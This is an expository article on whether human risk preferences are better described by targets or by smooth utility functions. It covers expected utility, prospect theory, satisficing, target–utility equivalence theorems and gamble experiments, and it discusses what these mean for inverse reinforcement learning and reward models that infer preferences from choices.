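# Are Human Risk Preferences Target-Based? The Evidence, and What It Means for Systems That Learn Preferences

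## Utility, targets and learning preferences from behaviour

Expected utility theory is the standard model of how people choose between options whose outcomes are uncertain but whose probabilities they know. In this model, a person assigns a value to each possible outcome and weights it by the outcome's probability. Rival models start from the observation that people often want to reach a particular level, such as the month's rent or last year's sales, and care less about how far above or below it they land. Both kinds of model can explain caution as well as gambling. Economists and psychologists have studied the difference between them since the 1950s. It also matters for machine learning researchers who build systems that infer what people want from what they do.

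### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

A lottery, also called a gamble or a prospect, is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The oldest way to value one is by its expected value, which is the sum of the gains, each multiplied by its probability. Daniel Bernoulli objected to this rule in a 1738 paper, published in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He argued that a very poor man who holds a ticket with an even chance of nothing or 20,000 ducats may sensibly sell it for less than its expected value of 10,000.

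Expected utility theory allows for this by averaging utilities instead of sums of money. If a lottery $L$ pays $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected utility is

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\,U(x_i).$$

A person whose utility is the square root of the money they receive gets an expected utility of 5 from an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing (half of 10 plus half of 0). A sure 25 dollars also has a utility of 5, so 25 dollars is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount this person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Economists call this person risk averse because the certainty equivalent is below the gamble's expected value of 50 dollars. It is lower because the square root is a concave function, one that flattens as it rises, so the first 25 dollars add as much utility as the next 75. A person with a convex utility function, which steepens as it rises, is risk seeking. If their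 utility is the square of the money, the same gamble has a certainty equivalent of about 71 dollars. Within expected utility theory, the shape of the utility function is the only source of a person's attitude to risk.

Experimenters can measure certainty equivalents from choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked 25 graduate students to choose between a gamble and each of seven sure amounts. A second set of seven amounts narrowed the range, and the certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest amount a student accepted and the highest amount the student rejected. For an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, the median certainty equivalent was 36 dollars. An analyst who assumes expected utility, with utility equal to money raised to some power, would conclude that the power is about 0.68.

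### Prospect theory

That curve fails badly on other gambles. It implies that a 5% chance of 100 dollars is worth about one dollar, but the students' median valuation was 14, nearly three times the expected value. Tversky and Kahneman accounted for such results with prospect theory, which differs from expected utility theory in two main ways. First, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, often what they have now, rather than valuing their final wealth. The value curve is S-shaped, concave for gains and convex for losses. It is also steeper for losses, so it has a kink at the reference point, but no gap. This extra steepness is called loss aversion, and the median student weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. To accept an even chance of losing 100 dollars, the students wanted a possible win of about 202. Second, people act as if small probabilities were larger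 than they are, and as if moderate and high ones were smaller, which is called probability weighting.

Probability weighting offers another explanation for the 36 dollars. The students' median value curve for gains was nearly straight, with a power of 0.88, but the fitted weighting function weights a 50% chance as if it were about 42%. Together they give a certainty equivalent of about 37 dollars. The 36 dollars could therefore reflect a strongly curved utility function, or a slightly curved one combined with distorted probabilities.

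### Targets

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon doubted that people make such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a simpler model in which the chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory (1) and unsatisfactory (0). For example, a person selling a house might regard 15,000 dollars or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. Psychologists call such a boundary an aspiration level. Simon anticipated the objection that a seller would rather have 25,000 dollars than 16,000. One of his replies was that offers often come one at a time, so the seller never gets to choose between the two. Another was that a two-valued function may be a fair approximation to a utility curve that flattens very quickly.

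In Simon's procedure, the chooser takes the first option found whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, without considering their probabilities. This can save a lot of effort. When Simon tried a procedure of this kind on two chess positions, it cut roughly 10<sup>24</sup> possible continuations to fewer than a hundred lines of play. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a house seller may start high and adjust as offers come in. Simon named the idea satisficing in a paper the following year, as Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) note in *Satisficing*, a review of the literature on it.

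A different use of targets came from finance, where the economist A. D. Roy proposed in 1952 that investors put safety first. In *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) state the rule in terms of a preset disaster level of wealth. The investor considers the affordable portfolios whose expected final wealth is at least that level, and chooses the one least likely to end below it. Minimizing the chance of ending below the disaster level maximizes the chance of reaching it, so that level is the investor's target. Unlike Simon's house seller, this investor needs probabilities and has to compare all the available portfolios.

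Later writers often conflate these ideas and add a third from prospect theory, so it helps to set out what each implies for behaviour.

Maximizing the chance of reaching a target is a complete rule for choosing between lotteries. If an outcome counts as 1 when it reaches the target $t$ and as 0 when it does not, the expected utility of an uncertain payoff $X$ is simply

$$1 \cdot P(X \ge t) + 0 \cdot P(X < t) = P(X \ge t).$$

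The utility function jumps at the target and is flat everywhere else. A person who strictly follows this function is indifferent between barely exceeding the target and far exceeding it.

Stopping at a good-enough option is a rule about search. It applies even where nothing is risky, such as when a shopper reads through a long list of flats with fixed rents, and its distinguishing feature is that the order of the options affects the choice. It can also be consistent with maximizing. In an appendix, Simon showed that the best acceptance price for a house seller who knows how likely each offer is on each day is the price the seller can expect to get by refusing today and carrying on. A seller who uses that price as a cut-off looks like a satisficer but is maximizing expected revenue. A cut-off in someone's search is therefore, by itself, weak evidence about the shape of that person's utility.

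Treating a goal as a reference point moves the kink of prospect theory from the status quo to the goal. Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as Reference Points*, argued that goals work this way. One of their problems, which the economist Jason Collins reproduces in *Reference dependence*, concerns two women who each do 35 sit-ups and stop, exhausted. Sally, who had aimed for 31, has a gain, and Trish, who had aimed for 39, has a loss. On this view, results beyond the goal still add value, though less per unit, and a shortfall of eight is worse than a shortfall of one. A person who cared only about the chance of reaching the goal would be indifferent to the size of the surplus or shortfall. *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running*, a field study of how satisfied runners were with their times, found a mixture of the two patterns, with loss aversion around the runner's goal and a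 jump in satisfaction at the goal itself.

### How machines infer preferences

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from choices, ratings or demonstrations. For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, such as driving, the usual method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, and the machine learns to act so that the total is high. IRL infers a reward function that would explain observed actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their two motives, which were to model how humans and animals learn and to obtain a reward function that an artificial agent can pursue. The second motive matters most for AI assistants, because people find it hard to write their preferences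 down.

No such method works without an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three common ones. The simplest is that the person acts optimally. Another, maximal causal entropy, has the person trade reward against keeping behaviour as random as possible. The third, Boltzmann rationality, describes a chooser who is noisily rational, with better actions more likely but mistakes possible. In a situation $s$, the probability of an action $a$ is

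$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward that the person can expect after taking $a$ and acting optimally from then on. The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At zero all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best action becomes nearly certain. Suppose the person with square-root utility can have a sure 36 dollars (utility 6) or the even chance of 100 (expected utility 5), and let these utilities stand in for $Q$. With $\beta = 1$ the model predicts the sure sum 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 3$ about 95%.

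Much of the data behind today's language models has an even simpler form. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers train a reward model on many such pairs, so that it gives each response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes this as the standard approach. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

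$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with $\beta$ equal to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score doesn't measure an absolute level of satisfaction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions that real data often violate, including that preferences never form a cycle and that a single number can summarize them. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), therefore presents the model as a local approximation, without claiming that human values really are a single number.

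Both formulas describe how noisy a choice is. The modeller chooses the score separately, and it could be an expected utility with a smooth curve or the probability of reaching a target.

### Bend or target?

People may avoid or seek risk because of the curvature of their utility function, or because they are trying to reach a target. Low-income farmers are a long-standing example. Economists commonly say these farmers are reluctant to invest in modern techniques because poverty makes them especially risk averse. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, instead proposes a safety-first rule, in which avoiding disaster takes priority over other aims.

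The question is hard to settle from a few choices. A tenant takes a sure 40 dollars over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. Square-root utility explains the choice, since it values the gamble at only 25 dollars. But the tenant may instead be 40 dollars short of the rent, in which case the sure sum is certain to cover the gap, while the gamble covers it only half the time. Asking about more sure amounts does not help, because a tenant who cares only about the rent accepts any sum from 40 dollars up and refuses anything less. The tenant's certainty equivalent is therefore 40 dollars, and an analyst can fit a smooth concave utility curve to that.

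Changing the gamble does help to distinguish the two explanations. If the prize doubles to 200 dollars, the fitted curve (a power of about 0.76) implies a certainty equivalent of 80, while the tenant with the rent gap stays at 40. In Tversky and Kahneman's data, the median certainty equivalent rose from 36 to 76 dollars when the prize doubled, which fits a power curve and counts against the idea that everyone's target is a fixed sum of money. But their students received a flat fee whatever they chose and had no bill to pay out of the winnings, so the result may not carry over to people who have one. The two explanations can also coincide. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) proved in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* that the utility of an outcome can be read as the probability that it meets an uncertain target.

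Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses of IRL. A system that only has to imitate someone can work with a false account of that person's motives, provided the imitation is good, but a system that has to understand what the person wants needs a correct account. Suppose the tenant's rent gap grows to 60 dollars and the same two options come up again. The sure 40 dollars no longer covers the gap and the gamble covers it half the time, so a tenant who cares only about the rent will gamble. An assistant that had attributed the earlier choice to a concave utility curve would predict that the tenant takes the sure 40 dollars and, if it chose on the tenant's behalf, would guarantee that the rent went unpaid. An assistant that wrongly assumed a target of 60 dollars would make the reverse error, giving up a sure 40 dollars for a coin toss on behalf of someone who simply dislikes risk.

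## When a target and a utility function are the same thing, and when they are not

The tenant knows to the dollar how much rent is missing, but many targets are uncertain. Someone saving for retirement can only guess how much will be enough, and a firm may not know what quality its customers will accept. A person who cares only about reaching such a target can make exactly the same choices as a person with a smooth utility function.

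### The equivalence theorem

Suppose a lottery $X$ pays $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, and let the target $T$ be a random quantity too. Assume that the two are independent, so that learning what the lottery paid would tell the person nothing about the target. A payoff of $x_i$ reaches the target if $T \le x_i$, so the chance of success is

$$P(X \ge T) = \sum_i P(X = x_i \text{ and } T \le x_i) = \sum_i p_i\,P(T \le x_i).$$

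The last step uses independence, since the probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their probabilities. The result is the expected utility formula with $U(x) = P(T \le x)$. On this reading, the utility of 100 dollars is the probability that 100 dollars is enough to meet the target.

A utility function can also be turned into a target if it never falls as money rises and has a lowest and a highest value. Rescaling the function to run from 0 to 1 doesn't change how expected utility ranks lotteries. Apart from a technical condition on what happens at jumps, the rescaled function is a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that some random quantity is at most $x$. That random quantity can serve as the target. In *Expected Utility without Utility* (1995), Castagnoli and Li Calzi proved this result for lotteries with known probabilities. Bordley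 and LiCalzi extended it to Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which people supply their own probabilities.

The square-root utility from the previous section becomes $U(x) = \sqrt{x}/10$ when rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for sums between 0 and 100 dollars. If we read $U(x)$ as the probability that $x$ dollars meets an uncertain target, 25 dollars has a 50% chance of meeting it. An even chance of 100 dollars or nothing also meets the target half the time, so its certainty equivalent is 25 dollars. The square root has no highest value over all possible sums, so it can be read as a probability only over a limited range of prizes, and Castagnoli and Li Calzi restrict the function to the prizes at stake.

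Choices alone cannot distinguish a fixed, independent target from a utility function, however much data we collect, because the two descriptions rank all lotteries the same way. In *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty* (1998), LiCalzi adds that neither can be called more rational or closer to observed behaviour, since whatever supports one supports the other equally.

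The theorem guarantees that a suitable target exists mathematically, but not that anyone has it in mind. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest several things the target might represent, such as what the person could get by declining the gamble, or a level of ruin that the person knows only roughly. They admit that they find none of their interpretations completely convincing.

### How the target's distribution shapes utility

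The slope of the utility function at $x$ is the target's probability density there, or roughly how likely the target is to lie close to $x$. If the density falls steadily as $x$ rises, each extra dollar is less likely than the last to turn failure into success. Utility is then concave and the person is risk averse. If the target is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range, utility is a straight line and the person is risk neutral.

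An exponential distribution gives a convenient example of a falling density. If the target is exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 dollars, then

$$U(x) = P(T \le x) = 1 - e^{-x/100}.$$

If the target is exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 dollars, a payoff of 0 never reaches it, and 200 dollars reaches it with probability $1 - e^{-2}$, about 0.865. An even chance of the two payoffs therefore succeeds about 43.2% of the time. Its certainty equivalent $c$ is the sure amount with the same chance of success, so $1 - e^{-c/100} \approx 0.432$ and $c \approx 56.6$ dollars. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because adding 50 dollars to both outcomes raises the certainty equivalent by exactly 50. In terms of targets, this property holds because the exponential distribution is memoryless. If someone has 50 dollars and learns that it is not enough, the remaining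 gap has the same distribution as the original target.

A density with a single peak gives the S-shaped curve of prospect theory, with the reference point at the peak. DellaVigna and LiCalzi (2001), in *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world*, work out the case in which both the target and the lottery follow normal distributions. If the target has mean $\nu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the lottery has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of success is

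$$P(X \ge T) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - \nu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The certainty equivalent is $\nu + a(\mu - \nu)$, with $a = s/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}$, so it always lies between the target's mean and the lottery's. Let the target have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and let the lottery have a standard deviation of 40, which makes $a$ equal to 0.6. A lottery that pays 150 on average is then worth 130 for certain, while one that pays 50 on average is worth 70. The same person is cautious about good lotteries and willing to gamble on bad ones.

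A kink in the utility function corresponds to a sudden drop in the target's density, so LiCalzi interprets loss aversion as a belief that the target is more likely to lie just below the reference point than just above it. That belief could explain loss aversion, but choices between lotteries cannot confirm the explanation because of the equivalence theorem.

A target that the person knows exactly is easier to detect, because its utility function is a single step, but one valuation is still not enough to reveal it. For any smooth utility function and any one continuous lottery, there is a known target that the lottery reaches with a probability equal to its expected utility. *Utility-Probability Duality* calls this target the aspiration equivalent. Under the exponential utility above, the aspiration equivalent is about 86 dollars for a payoff spread evenly between 0 and 200 dollars, and about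 98 dollars for one spread evenly between 0 and 400 dollars. If the person had one known target, the two figures would be the same.

Known targets can also produce extreme behaviour. For an investor with a given budget who maximizes the chance of reaching a fixed level of wealth, the best strategy is essentially all or nothing, according to *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013).

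### Payoffs correlated with the target

The derivation above fails when the lottery and the target are not independent. Suppose the target and the payoff are each 100 or 200 dollars with equal chance. If the two always match, the person succeeds every time. If they are independent, the person fails only when the payoff is 100 and the target is 200, so the chance of success is 0.75. If they always differ, the person fails whenever the payoff is 100, so the chance of success is 0.5.

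The payoff has the same distribution in all three cases, so a utility function of the payoff alone must give them the same value, which for this target is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75$. The person who cares about the target values the cases very differently. When payoff and target move together, the lottery is as good as a sure 200 dollars, and when they move in opposite directions, it is no better than a sure 100 dollars.

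*Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and Generalized Stochastic Precedence* (De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino, 2013) shows how large the effect can be. In an example adapted from one of its constructions, an index is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 100. A fund finishes 10 points below the index whenever the index is above 10, and 90 points above it otherwise. The fund's results have exactly the same distribution as the index's, but the fund beats the index only one time in ten. An investor who only wants to keep up with the index should therefore avoid the fund, while an investor with any utility function over final results is indifferent between the two.

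Correlation can even lead a person to choose a lottery that every standard utility function ranks lower. Suppose there are five funds with independent results drawn from the same distribution. The best of three funds is more likely than the best of two to exceed any given level, so anyone who simply prefers more money to less should choose the best of three. In another example from De Santis and colleagues, the target is the worse result of funds one and two. The better result of those two funds always reaches it. The best result of the other three misses it whenever all three finish below both of the first two, which happens one time in ten. A person with this target should therefore choose the better of funds one and two.

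Inflation can create this kind of correlation. Bordley and LiCalzi consider an investor who needs a higher return when prices rise quickly. Suppose the investor needs 6% in a year of high inflation and 2% in a year of low inflation, and both are equally likely. A portfolio that returns 8% when inflation is high and 3% when it is low always meets the target. A portfolio that returns 3% when inflation is high and 8% when it is low meets it only half the time, even though both portfolios offer the same nominal returns with the same probabilities.

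In this case, the simple remedy is to subtract inflation from both the returns and the target. If the target is then independent of the payoff, expected utility works again. More generally, a person with a correlated target still maximizes expected utility if an outcome is defined to include both the payoff and the target, with a utility of 1 when the payoff meets the target and 0 otherwise. The equivalence fails only when an analyst records the payoff but not the target.

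### Targets that move

A target can also depend on which options are available. LiCalzi uses this idea to explain the Allais paradox, a well-known violation of expected utility theory. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, 82% of people choose a sure 2,400 over a gamble that pays 2,500 with probability 33%, 2,400 with probability 66% and nothing with probability 1%. But 83% choose a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400. The second problem is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options, a change that cannot reverse a preference under expected utility theory.

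LiCalzi starts with a target that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2,500. In the first problem, the gamble meets this target 96.4% of the time and the sure sum 96%, so the gamble is the better choice. But a guaranteed 2,400 stands out, and people may start to see it as what they ought to get. If there is a 30% chance that 2,400 becomes the target, the sure sum meets the target 97.2% of the time and the gamble 97.15%. The sure sum is the better choice whenever that chance is above about 26.5%. In the second problem no sum is guaranteed, so the original target stays in place. The gamble on 2,500 meets it 33% of the time, against 32.6% for the alternative.

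A weakness of this explanation is that the theory doesn't fix the weights in advance. Another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems offers a 0.1% chance of 6,000 or a 0.2% chance of 3,000, and 73% of people prefer the larger prize. To account for this, LiCalzi has to assume that the chance of 6,000 affects the target more than twice as strongly as the chance of 3,000. Prospect theory also explains the Allais pattern, by assuming that people overweight the 1% chance of nothing, so the pattern alone is not good evidence for shifting targets.

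Targets may also change with experience. In DellaVigna and LiCalzi's model, a person repeatedly chooses the lottery most likely to reach the current target, and the target's mean is the average of past payoffs. Suppose the target is known, a safe lottery pays 100 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one pays 110 with a standard deviation of 50. At a target of 50, the safe lottery is more likely to reach it. But as safe payoffs accumulate, the target rises towards 100, and once it passes 97.5 the risky lottery has the better chance. In the long run, the person stays with the risky lottery. DellaVigna and LiCalzi prove that when all the lotteries are symmetric, the person eventually chooses the one with the highest expected value. An observer who had fitted a fixed utility function to the early choices would have predicted that the person would keep choosing the safe lottery.

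A target can move with the outcome and still be equivalent to a utility function. Bordley and LiCalzi describe a person whose target shifts part of the way towards whatever outcome occurs. If the original target is 100 and the person gets 140, a target that moves halfway rises to 120, and 140 is still above it. If the person gets 80, the target falls to 90, and 80 is still below it. The shift doesn't change whether the person meets the target, so the equivalence with expected utility holds.

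A person may also be less sure about next year's target than about today's. In Bordley and LiCalzi's example, the target's expected level stays the same but its variance grows with time, which makes the S-shaped curve less curved. In the normal example above, doubling the target's standard deviation from 30 to 60 raises the certainty equivalent of the lottery with mean 150 from 130 to about 142. The person's aims have not changed, but a certainty equivalent measured today would be too low for later decisions.

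### Several attributes at once

Many choices involve several attributes, such as a job's salary and working hours, or a house's price, location and facilities. With a single attribute, every increasing utility function with a lowest and a highest value can serve as the distribution of a target. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* (Tsetlin and Winkler, 2006) shows that with two or more attributes, some such functions cannot.

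To see why, suppose a person succeeds only by reaching targets on both attributes, so that $U(x,y) = P(T_1 \le x \text{ and } T_2 \le y)$. Compare a low and a high level of the first attribute, $a$ and $b$, with a low and a high level of the second, $c$ and $d$. The quantity

$$U(b,d) - U(a,d) - U(b,c) + U(a,c)$$

is the probability that the first target lies between $a$ and $b$ while the second lies between $c$ and $d$. A probability cannot be negative, so improving one attribute must add at least as much when the other is high as when it is low. That rules out attributes that can replace each other. Say a commuter gives a utility of 0 to having neither a car nor a bus pass, 0.8 to having either, and 1 to having both. The sum is $1 - 0.8 - 0.8 + 0 = -0.6$, so no pair of required targets can reproduce these preferences.

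Allowing partial credit helps. If reaching only the first target is worth $u_1$, reaching only the second is worth $u_2$ and reaching both is worth 1, the same sum equals $1 - u_1 - u_2$ times the probability that the targets lie in the rectangle. With $u_1 = u_2 = 0.8$, this reproduces the commuter's preferences. But the sign of $1 - u_1 - u_2$ is the same everywhere, so no target model of this kind can represent attributes that support each other at low levels and replace each other at high ones, as pay and free time may well do for some people. Tsetlin and Winkler also find that the equivalence holds for some well-known classes of utility function, and that partial-credit versions need less caution than pure distribution functions.

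When targets on several attributes do describe the problem, tools from engineering are useful. Bordley and Kirkwood (2004), in *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets*, compare the targets to the parts of a machine. A series system needs every part to work, while a parallel system needs only one. Suppose a flat has an 80% chance of being cheap enough and, independently, a 50% chance of being close enough to the buyer's workplace. It then has a 40% chance of satisfying a buyer who needs both and a 90% chance of satisfying a buyer who needs only one of them.

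### Models that make the target visible

Several models give a target a role that a smooth utility function cannot reproduce. The simplest adds the chance of success to ordinary expected utility. In *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility* (2008), Diecidue and van de Ven propose a model of this kind, which for an aspiration level $x_0$ can take the form

$$V(X) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) + \mu\,P(X \ge x_0) - \lambda\,P(X < x_0).$$

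Here $u$ is an ordinary utility function, $\mu$ is a bonus for success and $\lambda$ is a penalty for failure. Each outcome has a utility of $u(x) + \mu$ if it reaches the aspiration level $x_0$ and $u(x) - \lambda$ if it doesn't, so the model is expected utility with a utility function that jumps by $\mu + \lambda$ at $x_0$. Unless outcomes exactly at $x_0$ count as neither success nor failure, the probabilities of success and failure add up to one, and only the sum $\mu + \lambda$ can be inferred from choices. *An aspirational perspective on the negative risk-return relationship* (Bakó and Neszveda, 2024) includes the penalty but not the bonus.

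Suppose the tenant values each dollar equally and values paying the rent as much as an extra 30 dollars. When the gap is 40 dollars, the sure 40 is worth 70 and the even chance of 100 is worth 65, so the tenant takes the sure sum. When the gap grows to 60, the sure sum is worth only 40 and the gamble is still worth 65, so the tenant gambles. A tenant who cares only about the rent would switch in the same way. But the two tenants choose differently when the gap is 40 and the prize doubles to 200 dollars. The gamble is then worth 115 to the first tenant, who takes it, while the tenant who cares only about the rent still prefers the sure 40.

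The jump also differs from loss aversion. Bakó and Neszveda point out that missing the aspiration level carries a fixed penalty, however large the miss. If $u$ is concave, the person is risk averse whenever all the outcomes lie on the same side of the level, whereas prospect theory predicts risk seeking when all the outcomes are losses.

The psychologist Lola Lopes proposed a theory in 1987 that keeps the target separate from the rest of the evaluation. In the summary that *Aspirations as reference points* gives, people judge a gamble by its security, its potential and its attractiveness relative to an aspiration level. A security-minded person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes and a potential-minded person to the best. In the usual formal version, outcomes run from lowest to highest, and each step up from $v_{i-1}$ to $v_i$ counts according to a transformed probability of getting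 at least that far:

$$SP = \sum_i h\big(P(X \ge v_i)\big)\,(v_i - v_{i-1}).$$

With $h(D) = D^2$, which emphasizes security, an even chance of 0 or 200 dollars scores 50. With $h(D) = 1 - (1 - D)^2$, which emphasizes potential, it scores 150. The second criterion is the plain probability of reaching the aspiration level, and it can conflict with the first. Suppose a tenant who emphasizes potential needs 40 dollars for rent. On the first criterion, the gamble scores 150 and a sure 40 dollars scores only 40, but the sure 40 dollars is certain to cover the rent and the gamble has only a 50% chance. Prospect theory also transforms probabilities, so only the second criterion is evidence of a target.

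Other models account for how far short a person falls. Peter Fishburn's 1977 model of below-target risk measures risk as the average of $(t - x)^\alpha$ over outcomes below the target $t$, and counts outcomes above it as zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much the size of a shortfall matters. Suppose one option falls 10 dollars short half the time and another falls 100 dollars short one time in twenty. At $\alpha = 0$ only the chance of missing counts, and the first option is ten times as risky as the second. At $\alpha = 1$ the two are equally risky, with an average shortfall of 5 dollars. At $\alpha = 2$ the second is ten times as risky as the first. If a person values an option by its expected return minus a multiple of this risk, the utility function has a jump at the target when $\alpha$ is 0 and a kink when it is 1. When $\alpha$ is 2 the slope is continuous, so a person can care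 a great deal about a target even though the curve has no jump or kink there.

*Aspirational Preferences and Their Representation by Risk Measures* (Brown, De Giorgi and Sim, 2012) develops a broader class of models. Each level of satisfaction has a target and a rule for how much risk of missing it is acceptable, and an option's score is the highest level whose rule it satisfies. In a simple member of this class, the target is always 100 dollars, and higher levels require the average of a smaller share of the worst outcomes to reach it. For example, an even chance of 90 or 130 dollars and an even chance of 40 or 180 both average 110, and both reach 100 half the time. The first scores higher because the worst two-thirds of its outcomes average 100, while the second reaches that average only when the worst seven-eighths are included. Any option that never pays less than 100 gets the top score,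 so a person with these preferences is indifferent between a sure 100 and a sure 500. The class also includes expected utility with a concave utility function, so behaviour that fits the class is not in itself evidence of a target. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) extends the approach to several attributes.

### What choices can reveal

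We can detect a target from people's choices if utility has a jump, if preferences shift when the target shifts, or if choices depend on how outcomes correlate with a benchmark. A smooth, fixed and independent target produces none of these signs.

To find a jump, an experimenter needs gambles with outcomes on both sides of the suspected target. *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure* (Alaoui and Penta, 2022) identifies which choices distinguish a jump from a kink. Someone whose utility jumps at the target will gamble to escape even a tiny failure when failure is likely, and will avoid risk when success is likely. Someone with the kinked S-shaped curve of prospect theory will not gamble to escape a sufficiently small failure.

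Suppose two people both have a threshold at 100 dollars and are offered gambles that pay either 99 or 110. The first person's utility is the money received plus a bonus of 30 for reaching 100. The second person's utility has a kink at 100, with losses weighing 2.25 times as much as gains. If the chance of 110 is 5%, the gamble's expected value is 99.55 dollars. The first person prefers the gamble to a sure 99.55, because the sure amount can't reach 100, but the second prefers the sure amount. If the chance of 110 is 95%, both prefer a sure 109.45. Alaoui and Penta note that an experimenter can use reversals like the first person's to find the threshold without knowing it beforehand. A very steep but continuous utility curve would lead to the same choices as a jump unless the amounts were extremely close together. Experiments that looked for a jump at zero have had conflicting results, and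 Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven found no support for one in *No aspiration to win?*.

A shift in preferences is informative only if the person's wealth stays the same. Raising the rent by 20 dollars raises the tenant's target, but it also makes the tenant 20 dollars poorer, which may change the risks that people with ordinary utility functions take. With exponential utility, the loss would not change the tenant's choices among gambles, and with other smooth functions it would change the values of many gambles a little. If the tenant cares only about making the rent, preferences change sharply, but only for gambles with an outcome between the old gap and the new one. Prospect theory also allows the reference point to move, so a shift is evidence against a fixed utility function but does not show that the person cares about the chance of success.

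To test whether correlation matters, the experimenter keeps the odds of each payoff the same and changes only how the payoff moves with the benchmark. The benchmark should be something that doesn't affect the person's own wealth, such as a colleague's bonus, because a risk-averse person with other income has an ordinary reason to prefer payoffs that are high when that income is low. An employee who cares only about their own money is indifferent between a bonus of 100 or 200 dollars that rises and falls with the colleague's and one that does the opposite. An employee who wants at least to match the colleague succeeds every time with the first and half the time with the second. A preference for the first would show that the colleague's bonus matters, but it could also come from a dislike of falling behind that grows smoothly with the gap. The experimenter would still need to test for a jump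 where the two bonuses are equal.

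## Experiments with one-off gambles

The direct way to look for a target is to offer people gambles with known probabilities and some outcomes near it. Most experimenters assume that the target is zero, the line between winning and losing. If people care about that line, they should sometimes accept an otherwise worse gamble because it has a lower chance of loss. Data from outside the laboratory rarely show whether they do. Zeisberger (2022) points out in *Do people care about loss probabilities?* that even detailed trading records don't reveal what probabilities investors had in mind, so someone who avoids a stock may dislike losses or may just think a loss is more likely.

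### Moving gambles across zero

Payne, Laughhunn and Crum (1980), in *Translation of Gambles and Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior*, started with pairs of three-outcome gambles that paid nothing on average, then added the same sum to every outcome or subtracted it. For example, a wide gamble might pay 60, 0 or −60 dollars with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and a narrow one 20, 0 or −20 dollars with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. If we add 30 dollars to every outcome, the narrow gamble always wins, while the wide one still loses 30% of the time. If we subtract 30 dollars, the narrow gamble always loses, while the wide one still wins 30% of the time. A person with a concave utility function prefers the narrow gamble in both cases, and a person with a convex one prefers the wide gamble in both. Someone who mainly wants to come out ahead takes the narrow gamble after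 the addition and the wide one after the subtraction.

In the first of three experiments, 30 students at Duke University chose between 36 pairs of gambles. The original gains and losses ranged from 8 to 86 dollars, and the experiment shifted them by 26 or 30 dollars. The students received hourly pay or course credit, so their choices did not affect what they earned. Across the three experiments, one of which had high-level managers as participants, shifting the outcomes could reverse people's choices. The effect depended on whether the shift put one gamble entirely above or entirely below zero while the other still had outcomes on both sides. Zeisberger counts this study and a 1981 follow-up by the same three researchers as early evidence that people dislike a high chance of losing.

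The reversals are evidence against a utility function that bends the same way everywhere. They are weaker evidence for a jump at zero, because Payne and colleagues expected prospect theory's kinked, S-shaped curve to produce much the same reversals.

Payne later used a different manipulation in *It is Whether You Win or Lose* (2005). Respondents imagined owning a gamble with equal chances of 100, 50, 0, −25 and −50 dollars, and chose which outcome to add money to. Adding 25 dollars to either the −50 outcome or the −25 outcome raises the expected value by 5 dollars. Anyone with a concave utility function would add it to the −50 outcome, and so would someone with the median prospect-theory parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. But only adding it to the −25 outcome lowers the chance of a loss, from 40% to 20%.

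Payne's 375 respondents were most sensitive to changes that made a gain more likely or a loss less likely. The 151 respondents in a second study favoured reducing the chance of a loss even when this lowered the expected value. Payne found more support for the original 1979 version of prospect theory than for the 1992 version or expected utility theory. He concluded that theories of gambles with three or more outcomes, including both gains and losses, need to account for the overall chances of winning and losing.

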